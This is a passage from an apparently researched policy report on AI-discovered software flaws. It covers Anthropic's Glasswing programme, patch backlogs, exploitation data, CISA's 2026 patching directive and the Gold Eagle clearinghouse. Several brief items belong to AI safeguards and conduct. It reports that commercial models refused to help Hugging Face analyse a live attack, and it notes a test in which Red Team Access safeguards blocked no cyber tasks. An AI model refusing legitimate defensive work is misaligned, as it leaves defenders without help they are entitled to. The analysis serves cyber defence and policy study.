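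The comparison works only if published flaws would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing, and Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. Mosk found no significant difference in growth before the partners got the model, and no effect when the analysis was rerun as if the launch had happened in April 2025. Chinese law tightly controls disclosure, so the authorities could have distorted the results by holding back flaws after April, but published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193. These checks can't rule out that alarm over Mythos made large American firms search harder in April with whatever tools they had.

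### How many more flaws the firms found

The estimate for β is 0.784, which means that firms with access published about 120% more flaws than they would have if their monthly counts had grown like those of the Chinese firms. The average firm had published 29 a month, so the increase is about 36 a month. High-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%, or 23 a month. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as the others, so the increase was not limited to the memory errors that AI tools find most easily.

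Mosk's robustness checks still show an increase, but its size varies a lot. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm makes little difference. But Anthropic bars Chinese firms from all its models, so the 120% increase also includes what the American firms gained from Claude Opus 4.6, which went on public sale in February. When Mosk accounted for that model separately, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%.

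The increase was only about 40% relative to the 26 large firms outside China, and was borderline statistically significant. That comparison covers just two months of access, and it may understate the effect because some of the 26 could be among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April. Anthropic praised Oracle in its May progress report for finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, but did not say whether Oracle had the model.

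The firms' own security teams provide the most direct evidence that the model helped. The average firm published about four flaws a month found by its own staff before access, and about 32 afterwards. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports. But staff discoveries account for only about a third of the total rise, or two-fifths on a looser definition. Reports from outsiders also tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited in 2024. Outside researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so public AI tools may account for some of the increase.

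Epoch AI (2026) has since updated its count of serious flaws at 21 large organisations with data through July. The organisations published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. The count measures how much the workload grew, but without a comparison group it can't establish how much of that growth Mythos caused.

### Whether anyone fixed them

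The extra flaws could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. To check, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers and logs when it reported each flaw and when the maker shipped a fix. The Glasswing firms did not get slower at fixing flaws relative to other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users, whose security teams had no access to the model, still shipped fixes for flaws in the firms' software in a median of one day.

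These records leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month and had not disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, so most of the flaws found were either waiting for a fix or already fixed without an announcement.

Anthropic's later totals are much higher, but they don't settle whether giving defenders the model first makes software safer. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the company counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and 5,500 more from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of them were serious. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only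 some partners answered its survey. That estimate depends on the other partners having found many flaws too, and partners with little to report may have been less likely to answer. The total also counts flaws found, and finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it.

Outsiders can follow the repairs only for open-source software, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can compare them with those in Anthropic (2026).

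| Anthropic's findings in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. But there is still a backlog, and several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had no spare capacity. Some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code did much better. Customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because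 open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

The harshest outside assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and calls the result a staggering failure. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes, and neither source explains the difference. Even the higher count is small compared with the 5,087 reports. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's figures. It accepts part of the criticism but points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck's numbers are therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, but they do raise a fair concern about open-source software.

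VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real, because the ledger now marks more than 1,600 as duplicates. Both numbers can be right, since Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody else reported it first. The duplicates are still worrying, because other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue, and an attacker could have done so too.

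Claude rates flaws as much more severe than maintainers do, so its severity ratings need a large discount. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Bruce Schneier complains more generally, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to do so, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. As a partial remedy, it posts a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that the published details match.

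None of these sources measures whether users install the fixes. Mosk can tell when a maker released a fix but not whether a hospital applied it, and Anthropic gives the same warning about its count of patches. No one knows how many flaws remain in the firms' software, either. Doubling the number removed would be a great improvement if a few thousand remained but a minor one if a million did.

### What attackers did with the disclosures

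Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds. But Mosk also found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to the large firms outside China. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

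The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell because the total grew. If attackers exploit six flaws out of 400 and later six out of 1,200, the share drops from 1.5% to 0.5% while the number of exploited flaws stays the same. Most of the drop was in zero-days, as one would expect. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody is already using it in an attack, while code searches usually turn up flaws that attackers haven't used.

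The result is still mildly encouraging. Publishing many more flaws could have led attackers to exploit many more, but there is no sign that it did, even though public exploit code for the firms' flaws grew about as fast as the disclosures. But the numbers are small. In the main comparison, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months, against 59 in Glasswing products. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall, and Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established".

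A successful head start should eventually reduce the number of zero-days, because defenders will have removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. That hasn't happened yet. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect this early.

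Figures for the whole software industry are mixed. VulnCheck (2026) identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.43% of them by the day the flaws were published, down from 28.93% in 2025. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Garrity of VulnCheck thinks frontier models are more likely to help defenders for now. With less time before exploitation, that advantage depends more on how fast people install patches.

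All this evidence also comes from months when attackers did not have Mythos Preview, as far as anyone knows, and that period was bound to be short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was not far behind, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, although its public version restricts risky cyber work. AISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. A large company can repair much of its own code in that time, but after more than six months the open-source maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them, according to the dashboard.

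### Who is left out

After the launch, outside researchers reported fewer flaws in the Glasswing firms' code, because they were competing with company teams that had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Researchers were as likely as before to be active, so firms without the model got more attention from skilled people who might otherwise have searched Google's or Microsoft's code. This benefit is modest, because even among researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the drop is about one flaw per researcher every two years, and some of it may continue a decline that began in 2025.

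Giving defenders the model first also does little for the firms Anthropic excludes. Mosk's main result is a widening gap between American and Chinese products, and people outside China use the Chinese ones too. Most of the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which the attackers add to large networks of infected devices. They can use those networks to attack anyone, including the countries whose firms had the model.

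Small organisations benefit when Microsoft or Cisco fixes its products, but only if they install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws. They also can't count on ordinary commercial models for help during an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites the case of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into over the summer. Hugging Face reported that commercial models had refused to analyse material from a live attack, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

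General release would have helped all these defenders, but it would also have given attackers the same tool. Anthropic argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that releasing one without them would make it far cheaper for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Mosk's finding that attackers did not exploit the extra flaws does not rebut this, because it does not cover attackers who have the model themselves. Judging by the maintainers' backlog, an open release in April would have let attackers write exploits faster than volunteers could write patches.

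That argument can justify a delay of some months, but it weakens as substitutes spread. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes that companies check whether the argument holds each time they hold a model back, by asking which attackers could do harm only if the model were easy to get, and how much time and money different defenders would need to find a legal substitute. A restriction that leaves a small software company without any such tool may barely affect a well-funded intelligence service.

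Vetted access is a middle course between a closed circle and open release. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) favours it because a closed model benefits only the organisations the vendor privately selects. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks users' identities and gives them models with fewer restrictions, had expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by the time the paper appeared in May.

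Anthropic's three tiers, which it opened to applications in October, follow the same approach. The Hacker News reported the results of testing Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. The ordinary public safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, meant for work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, the safeguards blocked 46. Under Red Team Access, for people with permission to attack a system in order to test it, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Preventing misuse at that level therefore depends on how well Anthropic vets the people it lets in.

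## Demands for faster patching

Since April, governments have pressed harder for software makers to issue fixes sooner and for the organisations that run the software to install them. They also want banks and other regulated firms to prove that they can keep their own systems patched.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, their makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also fix flaws without delay or face fines. The United States has no comparable general law, but its government can refuse to buy a product, and it pools reports of flaws through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle.

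The strictest patching order applies to US federal civilian agencies, which must install fixes by deadlines set by the cybersecurity agency CISA. An agency that misses a deadline breaks a legal duty but faces no penalty. Most private companies have no government deadline for installing patches.

Regulated firms, especially banks, must show their supervisors that they scan for flaws, test their defences and can recover from an attack. Supervisors can fine firms and order changes, which makes this the most enforceable demand.

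### The American directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies that doesn't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason for the directive, because attackers who use AI may need less time to exploit a flaw once a patch is out. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA also linked the directive to Executive Order 14409, the 2 June order on voluntary testing.

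US deadlines for patching federal systems had been getting shorter for a decade. In 2015, agencies got 30 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. A 2019 directive cut that to 15 days and allowed 30 days for flaws one level less severe, according to the security company Flashpoint. Both rules relied on severity ratings, which are based on how much damage a flaw could do and don't account for whether anyone is exploiting it. Flashpoint counted more than 15,800 flaws in 2022 that were rated high or critical on the newer version of the usual scale.

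In 2021 CISA therefore started a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, and generally gave agencies two weeks to fix new entries. The 2026 directive revokes the 2019 and 2021 directives but keeps the catalogue. It sets the deadline for each flaw by four criteria, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from a security team at Carnegie Mellon University, defines as follows:

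- **Public exposure:** people whom the agency has not identified or does not trust can reach the vulnerable system over a public network such as the internet.
- **Known exploitation:** the flaw is in CISA's catalogue.
- **Automatable attack:** an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it.
- **Total control:** the attack gives complete control of the software, or reveals all the information on the system. CISA calls anything less "partial".

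CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw that has an identifier. Each agency has to work out for itself which of its systems are exposed.

The directive's table of deadlines, which CERT/CC reproduces as 16 possible combinations, shows that meeting any three of the four criteria triggers the three-day deadline. Chris Butera, the CISA official in charge of cybersecurity, also told reporters that "three or more" meant three days, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Press accounts differed on the number. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* put it at three, while CyberScoop gave the example of a flaw that meets all four. The law firm Wiley Rein also described the deadline in terms of all four in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

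Counting criteria doesn't work for the longer deadlines, where known exploitation and public exposure matter most. The 16 combinations reduce to these:

| The flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Meets any three criteria, or all four | 3 days |
| Is in the catalogue but meets no more than one other criterion | 14 days |
| Is not in the catalogue; is exposed, and either automatable or gives total control | 14 days |
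| Is not in the catalogue; is exposed only | 60 days |
| Is not in the catalogue and not exposed; is automatable | 60 days |
| Is not in the catalogue, not exposed and not automatable | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

For some flaws, the agency must also do a forensic check for signs that an intruder has already used the flaw, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in. The check is required if a flaw is in the catalogue, gives an attacker total control and meets at least one of the other two criteria.

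Patching can also destroy evidence, so the order of work matters. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the sequence CISA recommends. Within two hours of CISA listing the flaw, an agency decides whether it needs the check. During the rest of the first day, it copies evidence such as the contents of memory, which disappear when the machine is switched off, then installs the patch and starts to isolate the affected systems. On the second day, it looks for stolen accounts, movement to other machines and data gathered for theft. By the end of the third day, it should have a written report with a timeline.

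Agencies had to start revising their patching policies immediately and had 60 days to update their procedures. The patching deadlines take effect after 180 days, on 7 December 2026. They run in calendar days, so a flaw with a three-day deadline that CISA lists on a Friday must be patched by Monday. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) adds that the deadlines also cover cloud services and are shorter than those most well-run companies set themselves. Contractors are bound only if their contracts require it, but CISA told agencies to review those contracts.

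### Three invented flaws

Suppose an agency runs a website where people apply for benefits, and the web server has a flaw that gives an attacker total control. Anyone on the internet can reach the site, and a script can carry out the whole attack, but nobody has exploited the flaw yet. The flaw meets three criteria, so the agency has three days to patch it but doesn't have to look for intruders. If the agency takes the server off the internet, the flaw is no longer exposed and the deadline becomes 60 days.

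Attacks then begin elsewhere, and CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. Taking the server offline no longer gives the agency more time, because the flaw still meets the other three criteria. The agency again has three days and must also do the forensic check.

The second flaw is in a payroll system that only staff can reach. Attackers have exploited it at other organisations, and it gives them total control, but they can't automate the attack because they first have to trick an employee into opening a file. The flaw meets two criteria, including known exploitation, so the agency has 14 days to patch it.

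The third flaw is in a document reader on staff laptops. It also gives an attacker total control, but it is not exposed, attacks on it can't be automated, and nobody is known to have exploited it. The agency can leave it until the next major upgrade, which could be a long time away.

That last result is the weakest part of the rule. An attacker who is already inside the network could use the document flaw to take over an administrator's laptop and then reach everything the administrator can. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust makes a similar point in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. He argues that the criteria measure the damage to one component but not whether an attacker could use that component to reach privileged accounts. BeyondTrust sells tools for controlling such accounts, so Greene has an interest in the argument,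 but it is a good one. Attacks like the one Mythos Preview built on Linux depend on a chain of flaws, and a rule that ranks flaws one at a time will tend to rank some of them near the bottom.

Cyber-capable models also make the third criterion, whether an attacker can automate an attack, less stable, because they can now do work that used to need a person. If CISA updates its ratings as the models improve, more flaws will move into the three-day group; otherwise, agencies will be working from outdated ratings.

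### How much gets fixed

The best-known figures on repair come from the telecoms company Verizon, whose annual report on data breaches covers many kinds of organisations. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports its results for the flaws in CISA's catalogue. Organisations fully fixed 26% of those found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days.

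Attackers were known to be using these flaws, so one would expect organisations to fix them first. The figures also predate Mythos Preview and the surge in disclosures that followed it, so they show how far behind organisations already were but don't measure AI's effect on repair since then. "Fully" is also a demanding standard, since a company that patched nearly all of its machines may still count as a failure. However, an attacker may only need the one machine the company missed.

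No compliance figures exist for the new American deadlines because they have not yet taken effect, but CISA has already set deadlines just as short. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had until that Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attackers could use the flaws to take over a government web server without a password. It was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

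Agencies complied poorly with an earlier directive. In December 2024, CISA ordered them to adopt safer settings for their cloud services by June 2025. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). By February 2026, 78 had still not complied in full. Some hadn't blocked outdated ways of logging in or required a second proof of identity.

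The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. Federal law obliges agencies to comply, but CISA can't fine them or take over their systems. The 2021 directive on exploited flaws had no penalty for late repairs either. The 2026 directive has the same legal force, so an agency that took more than a year to change a login setting is unlikely to start patching reliably within three days because of it. Compliance may still be better than it was for cloud settings, because installing patches is different work and an agency that left a single setting unchanged counted as non-compliant.

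Butera said CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet the three-day deadline. Its evidence came from one large agency, where only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA expects the time saved on the second group to let agencies patch the first within three days.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. His doubt is reasonable, because one large agency is a weak basis for a rule that also binds small ones, and the share of urgent flaws could rise as AI makes attacks easier to automate. AFCEA notes that federal agencies have also had severe cuts to staff and budgets. In TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, the Forrester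 analyst Erik Nost says that usually only large agencies and companies have the resources to meet such deadlines. Automation could help, but Nost adds that most organisations don't yet let software make repairs without human help, and those that do mostly limit it to less important systems.

It may also be hard to tell which agencies are complying. They report repairs largely through a CISA monitoring programme, and GAO, Congress's auditor, has told CISA to address problems with the quality of its data.

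### What governments ask of companies

The first requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act concern reporting. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products that were on the market before the Act.

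None of this requires the manufacturer to fix a flaw by a given date. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to deal with flaws without delay and provide free security updates for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. Fines under the Act also begin then, with a maximum of €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Until then, a manufacturer that fails to report breaks the law but can't be fined under the Act.

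The reporting duty also does little about the flaws that AI models are finding. It applies only once attackers are exploiting a flaw, and most of the flaws Glasswing members found had no known attacks. There is a case for not requiring companies to report these, since a central file of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to a thief, but without the reports regulators can't see how large the backlog is.

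American and British authorities contacted banks within days of the Mythos announcement. Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell warned the heads of US banks, and the Bank of England said it was testing the risks. Neither step created a new legal duty. But the Federal Reserve, which Powell then chaired, also supervises large banks, and a chief executive who was warned in person will find it hard to tell an examiner later that the bank was unaware of the danger.

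The duties come from rules in place before 2026. Under EU law, banks must scan the systems behind their critical services for flaws at least once a week, and larger banks must let testers attack their live systems every three years. In New York, a financial company's chief executive and head of security must certify each year that the company complies with the state's cybersecurity rules, or admit that it doesn't. British banks must show that they can keep disruption to important services within limits they have set. American banks must report a serious computer incident to their regulator within 36 hours.

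These rules mostly let each bank set its own patching deadlines but require it to prove that its process works. For a single flaw, a supervisor can ask when the bank learned of it, when it tested the patch, how many machines have the patch and who accepted the risk of leaving the rest unpatched. These questions are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than a rule requiring a policy of patching within three days. But banks buy much of their software, and even with perfect records they can't install a fix that the supplier hasn't written.

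Smaller institutions get advice. *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, from NASCUS, the association of American state credit union supervisors, relays a review of why so much software is insecure. The review recommends using the criteria in CISA's directive to decide what to fix first. It also urges software makers to prevent flaws during design instead of reacting to each one. Prevention would do more than any patching deadline, but it wouldn't fix code already in use.

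Britain's NCSC also relies mainly on advice. Its head, Richard Horne, wrote in April that AI would make it easier, faster and cheaper to exploit weaknesses, and that organisations that had neglected the basics would suffer first, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. The agency wants defenders to adopt AI at least as fast as attackers do. In the summer it published a plan, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents that look for weaknesses would work with others that defend the system in real time.

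An organisation that ignores the NCSC usually faces no penalty. The main exception is that it may lose the chance to bid for some government contracts. These require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that obliges companies to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. Losing business may become the usual penalty in the United States too. Wiley Rein expects agencies to write CISA's deadlines into their contracts. In October, Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI had removed a contractor from Accenture after a missed patch led to a breach.

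### Whether shorter deadlines reduce harm

Cutting a deadline from 14 days to three helps if attackers would have struck between the fourth day and the fourteenth. VulnCheck's figures suggest that many attacks fall outside that period. The median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, so an agency that always met a two-week deadline would have patched at least half of the exploited flaws in time. Attackers were using nearly one in four of the exploited flaws by the day of publication, and no deadline could have prevented the first attacks on those.

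Later attacks are often worse than the first, however. Someone may use a new flaw quietly against a few targets, and criminals may then copy the method and try it on every machine they can find. A three-day deadline protects against these later attacks, which AI is likely to make happen sooner. This is a good argument for setting that deadline for exposed systems whose flaws attackers can exploit automatically.

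Most of the harm probably comes from flaws that stay unpatched for months. Organisations failed to fully fix about three-quarters of the known exploited flaws in Verizon's data, and the attacks the NCSC described in November used old, familiar weaknesses. For these organisations, meeting a 30-day deadline every time would be a large improvement. The most useful part of CISA's directive may therefore be its permission to put off fixing low-risk flaws, which gives staff time to finish the dangerous ones.

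A deadline can also start too late. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only when it has reliable evidence of attacks and there is a clear remedy, as Industrial Cyber's *CISA issues binding operational directive for federal agencies to review networks* explained when the catalogue began. An attacker who goes unnoticed for two months therefore has two months before the deadline starts to run. The 2026 directive partly solves this problem. It gives the benefits website in the first example a three-day deadline before anyone has attacked it, whereas the 2021 directive would have given it none. Wiley Rein points out that gaps remain for attacks that begin before CISA has listed the flaw and for flaws with no patch.

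Updates can cause damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update wasn't a patch for a vulnerability, but it reached customers' machines almost at once, as an emergency patch would. The usual precaution is to install an update on a few machines and wait before installing it on the rest. Three days is enough to do that for a web server with good automatic tests, but very tight for an old payments system that several others depend on.

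Banks have particular reason to patch carefully, because supervisors may penalize them for breaking their own systems by hurrying as well as for patching too slowly. In 2022, British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million over a botched computer migration in 2018 that locked customers out of their accounts. The risk of such failures is a reason for supervisors to test how well a bank installs and reverses changes, and to be wary of setting a single patching deadline for every system.

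Some industrial systems can't stop for a patch. A waterworks or a chemical plant may shut down for maintenance only once a year. The maker of a control system may refuse to support it if the operator changes the software without approval. Old equipment may have no patches because its maker no longer supports it or no longer exists. A three-day deadline would force these operators to break the rule or cut off the service.

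Organizations that cannot patch a system quickly can still reduce the danger by taking it off the internet, limiting who can connect to it and watching for intruders. CISA's directive allows for this in part by often giving a longer deadline for systems that are no longer exposed, and agencies with severe difficulty over a particular patch can ask CISA for help. Monitoring may also work well against AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC found in March that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. That was before Mythos Preview, and newer models may be quieter.

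Patching deadlines for users don't help the volunteers who maintain open-source software and already have a backlog of reports. If thousands of companies face a three-day deadline, many of them will ask the same few volunteers when the fix will be ready.

The Cyber Resilience Act handles this better than a deadline would. It puts no duties on volunteers who write code without a commercial purpose, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and pay no fines. It places the burden on companies that build the code into products they sell. From December 2027, a company that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. Many of these companies have paid engineers, and some already have models that can draft patches, though a volunteer would still need to check each patch before accepting it.

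## Pooling reports of flaws with the government

A vulnerability clearinghouse is a central office that collects reports of flaws, checks them, merges duplicates and passes them to whoever can fix them. It gives a government the findings but not access to the model that produced them. A bank could run Mythos on its own software and report only one of the flaws it found to the clearinghouse.

### Duplicate reports and conflicting ratings

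Most commercial software contains the same popular open-source components, so organisations that scan their own systems often scan the same code. They also tend to use the same few leading models, which probably search similar parts of the code. Suppose a bank, a hospital group and a cloud company all find the same flaw in a library that opens image files. The bank reports the line where the program crashed, the hospital group reports an earlier line that caused the crash, and the cloud company sends an exploit without explaining the cause. The maintainer has to work through all three reports to learn that one fix will resolve them all.

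The three may also disagree about how serious the flaw is. Strangers can upload images to the cloud company's website, so an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. The hospital's program opens only scans from its own machines, so an attacker would have to get inside first. Each organisation may be right about its own risk, but the maintainer still has to decide how soon to fix the flaw.

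Duplication also wastes money on searching. If three organisations pay to scan the same library, another library may go unscanned.

### How Gold Eagle works

The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, on 14 July 2026. It is based on section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order that also covers voluntary model testing. The order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

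Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. CISA has the clearest job of the three, because Gold Eagle feeds into its existing programme for disclosing flaws. That programme uses VINCE, a web platform where finders, software makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw privately. CERT/CC, the security team at Carnegie Mellon University, has run VINCE since 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

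Some launch-day accounts described VINCE as the place where reports arrive. In August CISA gave a different account, which Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, summarises: Gold Eagle sorts the reports first, and only those that qualify open a case in VINCE. Put together with what officials said at the launch, the path looks like this:

1. Somebody reports a flaw, or a participating team finds one with a model. Officials said that they would use Mythos for this.
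2. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and merges it with any duplicates.
3. If the report qualifies, CERT/CC opens a case in VINCE and contacts the maker, or several makers if their products share the code.
4. The maker writes a patch. A team of government and industry engineers is supposed to help decide what to fix first, and to help with the fixing.
5. CISA, the maker and the finder publish the flaw at the same time, if all goes to plan.
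6. The government tells agencies and infrastructure operators which patches are most urgent, and they install them.

The government has little control over whether patches are written or installed. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the launch announcement did not say whether anyone had committed to writing or installing patches, or how long participants would keep the findings among themselves.

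Officials said at the launch that reports were already coming in, but there are no known public figures for how many Gold Eagle has handled or how many patches have resulted. The government did not name the participants, though Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would join. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling flaws, advised in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that programmes like this should measure repair rates and times before they start. Without that baseline, nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle made a difference.

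### The 2015 information-sharing law

A company that reports an unfixed flaw in its own product creates evidence that it knew about the flaw. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former head of security at the US immigration service, raised a similar concern in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Companies have little information about how the government would protect them, and may be most hesitant to report flaws that have no fix.

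Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce this risk. The law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, which it defines to include vulnerabilities. It also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests, lets competitors share it without breaking antitrust law, and limits how regulators can use it. But a customer who loses data because of a flaw can still sue the company over the flaw itself.

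The law may not protect every report to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates warns that the law's protections apply only under certain conditions, and that a report sent through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the federal government. Independent researchers have weaker protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue them and states can still prosecute. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, VINCE accepts anonymous reports, but an anonymous finder can take less part in the discussion.

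The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with further brief gaps. Shortly before it was due to expire again in September 2026, a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December House lawmakers introduced another short extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). If Congress doesn't pass an extension, the law will lapse again.

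Members of both parties and the Trump administration support a long renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the law to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The committee's senior Democrat accused him of confusing the law with the cybersecurity agency, which has the same initials. Democrats take over the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan, who is likely to replace Paul as chair, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

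A White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The uncertainty seems to have done less damage than that so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. As a new programme, Gold Eagle depends on such organisations more than an established group does.

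### When a clearinghouse helps defenders

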